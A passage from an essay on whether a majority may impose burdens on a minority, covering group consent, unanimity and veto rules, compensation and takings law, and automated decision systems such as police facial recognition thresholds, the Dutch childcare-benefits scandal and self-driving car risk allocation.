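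Grill argues that the motives of a measure's supporters matter as well as their number. If most supporters of a gambling ban hardly ever gamble and want to save gamblers from themselves, their support does not make it any more reasonable to say that the gamblers agreed, however many supporters there are. But counting only people who agree for their own sake has an odd result. In Grill's example, 70 per cent of a group of 24 must agree in this way for a ban to pass. Twenty addicts want the ban for their own good, two people who rarely gamble want it for the addicts' sake, and two keen gamblers oppose it. The addicts are 83 per cent of the group, so the ban passes. If five more people who rarely gamble join and support the ban for the addicts' sake, the addicts' share falls to 69 per cent and the ban fails, although all five newcomers support it. If four more keen gamblers join instead, the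 share is 71 per cent and the ban still passes. Grill thinks it makes more sense to compare the people who agree for their own sake directly with those who refuse.

The size of each side's gains and losses also matters. Grill imagines a group of Spartan warriors whose captain is considering a ban on lounging in the courtyard. The ban would make almost no difference to 81 per cent of them, who like the spirit of it. The other 19 per cent can bear their training only because of the afternoons they spend there with friends. In an Athenian group, 81 per cent are desperate for a courtyard where they can talk, and 19 per cent mildly dislike the idea. Although the shares are the same, Grill thinks the captain could fairly report that the Athenians welcome the change, but not that the Spartans do.

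The city looks more like Sparta, since each of the 998,000 gains 10.5 hours of expected life and each of the 2,000 loses half a year. But if officials weigh the total gain to those who agree against the total loss to those who refuse, the city consents to the detention by about 1,198 life-years to 1,000. Grill recognises that once a rule counts everybody's net gains and losses, it no longer matters who agreed, and group consent amounts to a favourable cost-benefit analysis. The council's appeal to consent would therefore repeat the argument from the larger total.

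Grill's reason for respecting group consent also does not fit detention by neighbourhood. It fits addicts who vote for a gambling ban because they are limiting their own choices, but the 998,000 would limit only other people's. In a lottery everyone would risk their own liberty, so their agreement would carry more weight. Grill leaves open which rule is best, and finally suggests that it may be more sensible to look for a different justification for such policies.

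### Unanimity and its price

Requiring everyone's agreement is the surest way to stop a majority from agreeing on a minority's behalf. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something close to this for taxation in 1896. He thought it "a blatant injustice" to make people help pay for an activity that does not further their interests or even harms them. The economist Donald Boudreaux, who quotes the line in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), adds that Wicksell was on the political left.

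Wicksell said his essay, *A New Principle of Just Taxation*, offered a method more than a new principle. Parliament would vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and approval would require near-unanimity. If a bridge is worth more than it costs, there should be some way to divide the bill that leaves everybody better off. According to *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009), he argued that unanimous voting would guarantee that each person's benefits match what they pay.

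This method would stop the council unless it could offer the detainees enough to win their votes. But a veto protects whatever would happen without a vote, even if it is unjust. A slave-owner could have used one to block abolition. Wicksell saw this problem and made his method conditional on a just initial distribution of property.

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which side she would be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they divide the cost of collective decisions into two parts. *External costs* are what she expects to lose through other people's decisions. They fall as the number of people who must agree rises, and reach zero at unanimity. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise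 with that number. If *k* people must agree, she should choose the *k* that minimises

C(k) + D(k)

where C is the external cost and D the decision cost. If raising the requirement from 60 to 70 per cent would save her $50 in bad decisions and cost her $30 in extra bargaining, she should want to raise it.

If any resident could order the city to repair the road outside their house at public expense, the city would spend far too much on roads. If the city needed everyone's consent, each resident could demand most of the benefit in return for agreeing. Buchanan and Tullock expect bargaining costs to rise steeply near unanimity, and perhaps to approach infinity in large groups. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they treat these costs as the only rational economic justification for accepting anything less than unanimity, and they find nothing special about a threshold of 51 per cent.

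They think people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away basic rights or property. In their example, a city may need near-consensus among the owners of nearby land to change the permitted use of one piece of land. By the same reasoning, nobody would leave detention to a simple majority. But even a very high threshold does not protect a very small group. If the council needed 99 per cent of the vote, it could still detain the neighbourhood with 99.8 per cent in favour. The zoning rule protects people better because officials have to ask the nearby owners separately, instead of counting their votes among a million others.

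Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided into classes, races or religions, if one coalition already has a clear advantage. A person may accept the risk of losing some votes if she expects to win others, but a small religious minority that expects to lose every vote on security has no such reason. Requiring unanimity can also do harm. They argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that people are worse off when they fail to act together and doing so would have helped, and in the city that harm is the loss of 30 lives.

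### A veto in proportion to size

A compromise would let a minority block some options but not all. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops such rules. Each voter ranks a list of options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The rules then determine which options have society's consent, and somebody chooses among those later. All the options may pass, or none. The paper gives three grounds for blocking an option: too few people approve of it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

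To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues propose the *Disapproval Veto Core*, which adapts an idea that the French economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and

share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − group's share of voters

A united group with a tenth of the votes can therefore veto roughly the tenth of the options that its members rank lowest. The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* uses the same test, but divides the size of the group by the number of people who approve of the option instead of by the total number of voters. This adds little to the power of small groups but much more to the power of groups approaching half the voters. It also ensures that no option passes unless at least half the voters approve of it.

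Suppose 100 voters consider 20 options. Ten of them disapprove of every option and all rank the options in the same order, while the other 90 approve of every option. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, the ten can block an option only if they prefer more than 90 per cent of the options to it. They can block their worst option, because they prefer 19 of the 20 (95 per cent) to it, but not their second worst, because they prefer only 18 (exactly 90 per cent) to it. Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, their weight is 10/90, so the threshold falls to about 89 per cent and they can block their two worst options.

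These vetoes are much weaker when the list of options is short. If the council asks only whether to impose the detention, objectors have only one option they prefer to it. The table gives the share of the vote that a united group needs to block its worst option when everyone else approves of that option.

| Options on the list | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% | More than 33.3% |
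| 4 | More than 25% | More than 20% |
| 20 | More than 5% | More than 4.8% |
| 500 | More than 0.2% | More than 0.1996% |

With two options, the Disapproval Veto Core protects no minority at all, and the Approval-Weighted Veto Core protects a minority only if it is larger than a third. The 2,000 detainees are exactly 0.2 per cent of the city. They could block the detention only if the list had at least 501 options under the Disapproval Veto Core, or 500 under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core.

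Whoever writes the list therefore has a great deal of power. A council that wanted to detain people could offer only two options, or add dozens of variants of the detention so that the objectors could veto only the worst few. The strength of the veto depends on how many people object, not on how much they stand to lose. The 2,000 would have no more power to block six months in a cell than to block a parking fee they ranked equally low.

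Comparing the detention with better options could help them more. If at least one option is acceptable to everyone, Dong and colleagues would exclude every option that anybody rejects. Otherwise they compare options in pairs, and a voter who accepts both options in a pair does not count for either. Suppose the council can choose between the detention and extra police patrols, and 998,000 residents would accept either. Only the 2,000 who reject the detention count, so the patrols win. But if 2,000 other residents called the patrols unacceptable, the detention would remain an option. The paper assumes that voters answer truthfully, and its method does not prevent them from answering insincerely.

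Dong and colleagues used five datasets to compare their rules with a simple majority threshold, which passes any option that at least half the voters approve. The threshold passed at least one option that a minority could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core in 50 of 319 sets of AI-generated responses to ethical questions, 37 of 60 kidney-allocation cases and 115 of 600 computer-generated elections, but in none of the nine political elections or the 60 cases about self-driving cars. The Disapproval Veto Core passed at least one option that fewer than half the voters approved in every political, kidney and self-driving case. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both problems in all five datasets.

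These results show that majority approval can hide strong objections from a minority, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. The researchers simulated the kidney patients, generating their characteristics at random and scoring them using the priorities of 301 survey respondents. In the data on AI responses, anyone who did not flag a response as unacceptable counted as approving it, and the researchers left out questions for which nobody had flagged any response. None of the datasets had more than 100 options per case, so a group as small as the city's detainees could not have blocked any option.

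The paper says readers may substitute "approval" for "consent" without misunderstanding it. "Approval" seems the better word, because a detainee who ranked the detention last and saw it pass anyway has not agreed to it.

### Gains that could compensate the losers

If the council cannot win the detainees' votes, it may try to compensate them for their loss. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed related tests that economists now call *Kaldor-Hicks efficiency*. In the usual form of the test, a change passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and threatened landlords' incomes. He thought economists could recommend free trade because the country could afford to compensate the landlords, but he considered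 whether to do so a political question.

The city might well pass. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $10 million, so saving the 30 lives would be worth at least $300 to each resident. A payment of $100 from each resident would raise $100 million, enough to give each detainee $50,000. If that made up for six months in a cell, each of the other residents would still be at least $200 better off.

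If nobody pays the detainees, though, each has lost half a year and received nothing. Their compensation is only hypothetical, as their consent was. It may show that the gain is large compared with the loss, but people who raise the objection from consent already accept that.

Measuring losses in money also makes it cheaper to burden the poor. In six months of detention, a person who earns $30,000 a year loses $15,000 in wages, and one who earns $200,000 loses $100,000. If the council counted only lost wages, it could save $170 million by detaining 2,000 people from the poorer group instead of 2,000 from the richer group.

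Actual payment at least gives voters a reason to ask whether the measure is worthwhile. A family of four that supports the detention when it is free may reconsider if it must pay $400. Payment therefore partly serves the purpose of Justice Jackson's demand that officials burden everyone alike, but it gives the detainees no say.

### Paying people who cannot refuse

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, whether or not the owner agrees. *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) contains a famous explanation of why. Rice Shipbuilding was making 11 boats for the US Navy when it defaulted on the contract. The government took over 10 unfinished hulls and the remaining materials, as the contract allowed. Suppliers whom Rice had not paid had liens on the boats and materials, which entitled them to have the property seized to settle the debt. But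 the law did not let them seize government property, so their liens became useless.

The Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the suppliers what their liens had been worth. Justice Black, who had upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans 16 years earlier, wrote the opinion. He said the government may not force some people alone to bear burdens that "in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public as a whole." Three justices dissented, arguing that the government had only used its ordinary power to acquire property by contract.

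Black's principle seems to fit the detainees well, since the council would make 2,000 people bear the cost of everyone's safety. But that case was about property, and the Court did not apply the same rule to liberty in *Hurtado v. United States* (1973). The government paid $1 a day before trial to witnesses who were jailed because they could not afford bail, and a group of Mexican citizens objected. The Court held that detaining a witness is not a "taking", and that Congress could reasonably pay very little for it, particularly since witnesses have a public duty to testify. Once the trial began, the witnesses were entitled to the ordinary $20 a day. In a separate opinion, one justice stressed that the government was jailing innocent people it had not charged with any crime.

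There is a reason to treat property differently, but it does not justify paying detainees less. A lien is useful only as a way to get money, so a supplier who receives its full value has lost little except the power to refuse. If a railway has to cross 200 plots of land and every owner has that power, the last to sell could demand most of the railway's value, as Buchanan and Tullock's account of bargaining predicts. In such cases payment can reasonably replace consent.

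Compensation is a worse substitute for consent when someone loses a home, because the market price does not include what the home is worth to the person who lives there. Wilhelmina Dery was born in her house in New London, Connecticut, in 1918, and had lived there all her life when the city decided to take it for redevelopment. The Supreme Court allowed the taking in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005).

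Six months of freedom are even harder to price. Some residents of the city would gladly give them up for $50,000, while others might refuse $500,000. If the council detained only those who accepted its offer, it would have their consent and would not need a substitute for it, but the attacker would probably not accept.

Officials also should not assume that everyone who turns down money is bargaining for more. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store. About 51 per cent said they would accept the store. When the researchers offered yearly payments as well, support fell to about 25 per cent. Some people who would bear a burden for their country may be unwilling to do it for money.

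Payment comes closer to consent when the people who receive it can also say no. Finnish law let the municipality of Eurajoki reject a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel. Its council voted 20 to 7 in 2000 to accept the store, expecting jobs and tax revenue in return. Seven members voted against it, so this was still consent by a group, but the group was the one that would live beside the store. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 and overrode the state's objection in 2002, and the project later stalled.

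When people cannot refuse, paying them for a loss that money cannot restore is more like paying damages than paying a price. American federal law allows up to $50,000 for each year an innocent person spends in prison after a wrongful federal conviction, half the rate the city would pay. Such payments make a wrong less bad, as did the redress for interned Japanese Americans, but it does not follow that the government may imprison people it knows are innocent as long as it pays them. The city's detainees could likewise take the $50,000 as money the council owed them without accepting that it had any right to lock them up.

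## Automated systems that choose who bears the cost

The council could let software pick the people to detain instead of drawing lots or emptying a neighbourhood. An *automated decision system* is software that decides, formally or in practice, how an authority or company treats a person. Banks use them to score borrowers, tax offices to choose which claims to inspect, and police forces to match faces. The conflict between the few and the many is the same, but someone has to resolve it in advance and in numerical terms.

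### A rule set in advance

A police officer at a checkpoint decides case by case, and may be unable to say how suspicious a driver has to look before she stops him. Software usually gives each person a score, so someone has to set a numerical *threshold*, and the police act on everyone whose score passes it. Whoever sets it decides in advance roughly how many innocent people the police will stop for each attacker they catch.

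Suppose officials think that missing an attacker is 50 times as bad as stopping an innocent person. They should then stop someone whose probability of being an attacker is *p* whenever

50 × p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The police will therefore stop a man who is 97 per cent likely to be innocent. If officials change the 50 to 500, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent. The figure looks technical, but it expresses a moral judgement about how many innocent people the police may stop to catch one more attacker.

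When this judgement is written into software, an outsider can run the software on thousands of photographs and count its mistakes, which nobody can do with an officer's hunches. But software also tends to repeat its mistakes. If cameras scanned a million residents every day and wrongly flagged 2,000 of them, there would be 730,000 false alarms a year. If the errors fell at random, about half the residents would have at least one false alarm in a year, and only about one in a thousand would have more than four. If the cameras wrongly flagged the same 2,000 people every day, each of those people would have 365 false alarms and everyone else would have none.

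Everybody walks past the same cameras, so the rule formally applies to everyone. But it doesn't spread the burden as Justice Jackson wanted, and most voters have little reason to object to it.

### Two thousand false alarms

Suppose that 100 of the city's million residents are attackers. A screening tool flags 90 of them, along with 2,000 innocent people.

| | Attackers | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
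| Flagged | 90 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 997,900 |

The police could truthfully say that the tool catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.2 per cent of innocent people, even though only 90 of the 2,090 people it flags, or about 4 per cent, are attackers. Innocent people outnumber attackers so heavily that even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. The tool's overall accuracy is even less informative, because it classifies about 99.8 per cent of residents correctly, while a tool that never flagged anybody would classify about 99.99 per cent correctly.

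Now suppose that 200 of the false alarms fall on a minority of 10,000 people. They are 1 per cent of the population but bear 10 per cent of the false alarms. Each of them has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 11 times anyone else's chance.

A designer choosing between versions of the tool might try to minimise

total harm = (a × attackers missed) + (b × false alarms)

If *a* is 50 and *b* is 1, the total is 500 + 2,000 = 2,500. The second term is 2,000 whether 20, 200 or all of the false alarms fall on the minority, so the total doesn't show the sacrifice. An engineer with no dislike of the minority might find an adjustment that spares 300 people in the majority and wrongly flags 250 more in the minority. The total falls by 50, so the adjustment counts as an improvement, although the minority's share of the false alarms rises from 10 per cent (200 of 2,000) to 23 per cent (450 of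 1,950).

The weight *b* can also hide how much each flagged person loses. If the police question each one for an hour, the 2,000 innocent people lose 2,000 hours in total. If the police detain them for six months, as in the council's original plan, they lose 1,000 years. The software's output is the same in both cases, and its designers may not know which the police will do.

A flag is also weaker evidence against some people than others. Suppose the minority has one attacker, which is its proportional share, and the tool flags him. Then 1 in 201 flagged members of the minority is an attacker, compared with about 1 in 21 flagged people elsewhere. If Lazar is right that harming people is worse the more likely they are to be innocent, detaining everyone the tool flags wrongs the flagged members of the minority more seriously than the other people it flags.

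Officials can expose the problem by counting each group's false alarms separately, and they can set a limit for each group. They may then have to choose between two kinds of equality. In 2016 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues, and separately the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that if two groups contain different proportions of offenders, an imperfect score cannot in general have the same error rates for both groups and be equally strong evidence against both. In the city the proportions are the same, so a better tool could be equal in both ways.

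### The threshold that British police chose

British police forces search a national database of custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software they used by running pictures of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 police photographs. The volunteer was in the database for some searches, which tested whether the software would find them, and absent for the others, so any match in those was false.

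| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more people in every thousand searches for someone who is in the database. In every thousand searches for someone who is not in the database, it produces 87 additional false matches if that person is a Black woman and fewer than one if that person is white. The people at risk are lookalikes in the database, who are mostly of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the search photograph.

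The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly ranked first if police searches followed the pattern of arrests and the threshold were 0.70. Black women made up about 1 per cent of the arrests it used but 9 per cent of these false matches, while white men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false matches. The estimates are only a rough guide because the test database had equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one.

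Police chiefs had already faced this choice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and a month later the chiefs reversed the order. The Information Commissioner's Office, the national data regulator, learned of the bias only late in 2025, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

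The fall from 56 to 14 per cent is weak evidence of a loss in security, because both figures include false matches as well as correct ones. The laboratory used clear photographs of its volunteers, and a high threshold might miss many more genuine suspects in street-camera images. But the chiefs would have needed to separate the useful leads from the useless ones to know how much the lower threshold added to security. Waldron demanded the same kind of evidence from governments that wanted a "new balance" after September 11.

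The Home Office, the interior ministry, answers that trained officers review every result and says it has bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. If a false match only makes someone appear briefly on an officer's screen, it isn't an imposed sacrifice. But nobody knows how many innocent people the police went on to question, and in the United States false matches have put people in jail.

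### Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union represented him, and its *Williams v. City of Detroit* explains the mistake. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and a search matched a blurry picture from the security video to Williams's expired driving licence. Police then showed a line-up that included his photograph to a security contractor who had watched the same video but had not seen the theft in person, and she picked him out.

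A second check can make a weak match much more useful, provided it is independent of the first. In the city's example, a check that cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and none of the attackers would leave 90 attackers and 20 innocent people under suspicion, so 82 per cent of the suspects would be guilty. A line-up based on a face-recognition match is not an independent check, and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls it "a rigged lineup". The software picks out a person who looks like the thief, and the witness is then asked who looks like the thief.

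White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and accepted new rules. Detectives may no longer hold a line-up based only on a facial recognition match, or seek an arrest warrant with only a match and a line-up. They need independent evidence and the approval of two supervisors. The city also had to audit its cases back to 2017. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

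Other police forces have since made the same mistake. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports the ACLU's count of at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of bad facial recognition matches. Police arrested one of them, Jalil Richardson, in North Carolina over the sale of a stolen car 400 miles away in Florida. His time cards showed that he had been at work. He spent 86 days in jail and said that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children as a result. Most of the known victims are not white, but Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* describes Angela Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee whom police jailed over a fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She lost her house, her car and her dog.

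Police often know that a face recognition match isn't proof. According to the ACLU of Maryland, officers in most of the known cases had been warned of this and made the arrest anyway. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongfully arrested man sue a detective, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime without the software's suggestion.

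Williams's arrest was a mistake. The detective thought he was guilty, and nobody in Detroit decided to sacrifice him for the safety of others. But suppose officials keep using a system once they know that it will lead to some wrongful arrests, and roughly who will be affected. Those arrests are then a foreseen harm, accepted in order to catch other people, like deaths from a higher speed limit. They also fail Dworkin's test of necessity, because in case after case, checking a time card or a bank record would have spared the suspect with almost no loss of security for anyone.

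### Cameras in the street

Police also use *live* face recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police is one of its main users in Europe. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) puts the force's list at about 17,000 people. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* covers a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) describes a less successful £320,000 trial by the railway police.

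| Use | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London railway trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | None directly |

In a 2026 trial in Western Australia, police scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. The force published an error rate of 0.0009 per cent, the share of all scanned faces that set off a false alert. About 4 per cent of the alerts were wrong, which is the more useful figure for someone an officer has just stopped.

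That is still the reverse of the city's screening tool, where about 96 per cent of the people flagged were innocent. The results differ mostly because the cameras match faces to photographs the police already hold, while the city's tool has to predict which strangers will become attackers. Figures from watchlist cameras are therefore poor evidence that software could pick out future terrorists.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were Black, and that police arrested none of them. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, and police may use the cameras more in areas with many Black residents, which could also explain the disparity. Even at one false alert per 300,000 faces, a network that scanned 10 million faces a day would produce about 12,000 false alerts a year.

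The benefit is harder to measure. The police say that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same months a year earlier, but without figures from a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

Critics also object to accurate cameras, because police who use them treat every passer-by as a potential suspect. For most people this burden is closer to the airport shoe check than to detention. It could be heavier for someone going to a protest, and the police first used the cameras at a protest in May 2026. The High Court ruled in April 2026 that the force's use of the cameras was lawful, and the government has promised a statute to regulate them. Elsewhere, Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police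 use* (2026).

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A false alarm can also ruin someone who is never arrested. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications staff would inspect, and the model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

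The software only chose whom to inspect. Officials caused the ruin by applying the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove a small payment to a childminder might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach for years. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed parliament, ministers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

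Under the repayment rules, a family could lose its home because of a false alarm. A designer who assumed that a false alarm would mean only an hour of paperwork would have given it too low a weight. To set *b* accurately, someone has to trace what happens to the flagged person at every later stage, including the appeal.

Republic World's *Not Just an Indian Problem* (2026) puts the number of families affected at more than 26,000. Like some other accounts, it mistakenly calls the system SyRI. SyRI was a separate programme that combined records from several government bodies to look for welfare and tax fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because its lack of transparency and safeguards violated the right to private life, a ruling that did not require the judges to find that SyRI had ruined anyone.

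Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did similar damage with simple arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019 the government averaged welfare recipients' yearly income over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, and properly claimed benefits in the second, appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight and received a demand for repayment. The average was correct, but it did not show that the person had earned nothing while claiming benefits.

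### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some of these uses and regulates others. Since February 2025, police in the EU may use live face recognition in public places only to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing such uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

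The Act also forbids using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. The city's tool would be illegal if it worked that way. Police may use software to support a human assessment that already relies on facts linked to a crime. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security, so an intelligence agency might be free to run the tool even if the police could not.

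Further rules that do not apply yet cover searches of stored footage and software that helps decide who receives public benefits. They will forbid the police from making a decision that harms someone legally based only on a face match. In most cases, two people will have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if both only look at the same two photographs, they could repeat the mistake in the Detroit line-up.

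The exceptions resemble threshold deontology, since a grave enough danger lifts the ban. But the Act describes the danger in words and sets no maximum number of false alarms, in total or for any one group. The police and their suppliers still have to choose the number that determines how many innocent people an operation will affect.

### Consent to a system one does not know about

Few of the people these systems assess have agreed to it. Williams's only dealing with the system was applying for a driving licence. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that consent can rarely justify an automated decision system when the stakes are high.

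They begin by separating how well someone uses power from whether that person is entitled to it. Being much better than a friend at investing doesn't entitle you to take over the friend's finances. Likewise, showing that a system is accurate, fair and efficient doesn't show that its operators may use it to decide other people's fate. One way to become entitled is to get those people's consent. The argument that this usually fails has three premises.

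1. Consent is valid only if it is informed and voluntary.
2. People often do not know that a system is judging them, and many could not understand how it works if they did.
3. People often have no reasonable way to refuse.

The third premise is especially well supported. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. If every lender scores its customers by computer, a borrower can avoid the software only by not borrowing. A school without automated admissions may be too far away. Poor people, whom a mistake would hurt most, have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is least likely to be valid.

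The second premise needs qualifying, because patients can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding how it works, provided they know the main risks. Likewise, people may not need to understand how a model works, but they do need to know that somebody is using it, how often it is wrong, and what happens to those it gets wrong. Operators could disclose all of this. London's police put up signs near their facial-recognition cameras, so passers-by can at least know about the scan. But the force plans to put cameras across the West End, London's theatre district, and Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports a campaigner's complaint that people must now give up their privacy to see a play.

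Stone and Mittelstadt accept that consent can work when little is at stake, because people can then reasonably go without the service. For more serious decisions they consider two alternatives. One comes from Rawls's later work, in which power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Citizens have to defend these essentials with *public reasons*, which do not depend on any one religion or moral outlook. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons are enough to set a threshold, because reasonable people disagree about how many defendants who would not have reoffended a court may jail to stop one who would.

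Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over the decision. Parliaments already let insurers set their own premiums within limits fixed by law. They could similarly set limits for automated systems and leave the technical work to experts, so voters would not have to design the software. Real democracies give rich people more influence than poor people, but Stone and Mittelstadt think a flawed vote can still provide some legitimacy.

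The British database threshold had none of this support. The people in the photographs had not consented, the police did not defend the choice in public, and Parliament did not authorise it, though it could do so by statute.

Democratic authorisation would not answer the objection from consent, however. In a vote on the screening tool, the minority of 10,000 would have 1 per cent of the influence and bear 10 per cent of the false alarms. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves say that democratic authorisation equalises power but does not guarantee a just outcome. A vote can give an elected council the authority to set the threshold, but people can still object that the threshold it chose wrongs them.

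### Whom a car should save

The software in a self-driving car may have to divide risk between passengers and other people. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans online. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But respondents preferred to buy a car that would protect them. When they imagined that the government required cars to minimise deaths, their typical willingness to buy one fell from 59 to 21 on a scale of 100. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, such a rule could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying them.

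A person can approve of a rule without agreeing to be harmed under it. A buyer who knows that a self-driving car may sacrifice her, and buys it anyway, has come close to consenting, while a pedestrian has had no such choice. This is a reason for the car to put more of the risk on its passengers, though a weak one when the passenger is a child or has only called a taxi.

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) argues that when cars divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, society has to agree who will benefit and who will lose out, because the two groups have opposed interests. An autopilot, by contrast, needs only a pilot to supervise it, because everyone aboard wants to land safely. Rahwan and his colleagues had already collected over 30 million answers from the public about imaginary crashes. Such surveys reveal what people prefer, but a majority can prefer something unfair. The results,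 published in 2018, showed that respondents tended to favour saving the young over the old.

A German government commission ruled this out in 2017. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and its reasoning follows that court's ruling on hijacked planes. The commission's ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between possible victims by personal features such as age, and it prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another. Under the rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. It does allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

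These statements seem to conflict, since a program that reduces injuries has to compare numbers. The commission distinguished between sacrificing someone who is safe and choosing among people who are already in danger. A car whose brakes have failed might be permitted to steer towards one person in its path instead of five, but not to swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander. The members could not fully agree even about steering towards the one person. A 2021 German law requires cars to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, but does not repeat the ban on offsetting.

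The best argument for letting cars swerve is ex ante. Nobody knows in advance who will be in which crash, so a rule that minimises deaths seems to make everyone safer. Suppose a city has ten emergencies a year. In each, three passengers will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill one pedestrian. Of the city's million residents, 900,000 ride in cars and 100,000 never do, and everybody walks equally often.

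| Each person's yearly risk of death | The 900,000 who ride and walk | The 100,000 who only walk |
|---|---|---|
| Cars never swerve | 33 in a million | None |
| Cars minimise deaths | 10 in a million | 10 in a million |

The rule of minimising deaths saves 20 lives a year and is in the interest of people who ride in the cars. People who only walk, many of them too poor to use the cars, get nothing in return for their added risk. Frick's theory would still allow swerving, because forbidding it would raise a rider's risk by more (23 in a million) than allowing it raises a walker's (10 in a million). But the manufacturers could not truthfully tell the walkers that the rule was in their interest.

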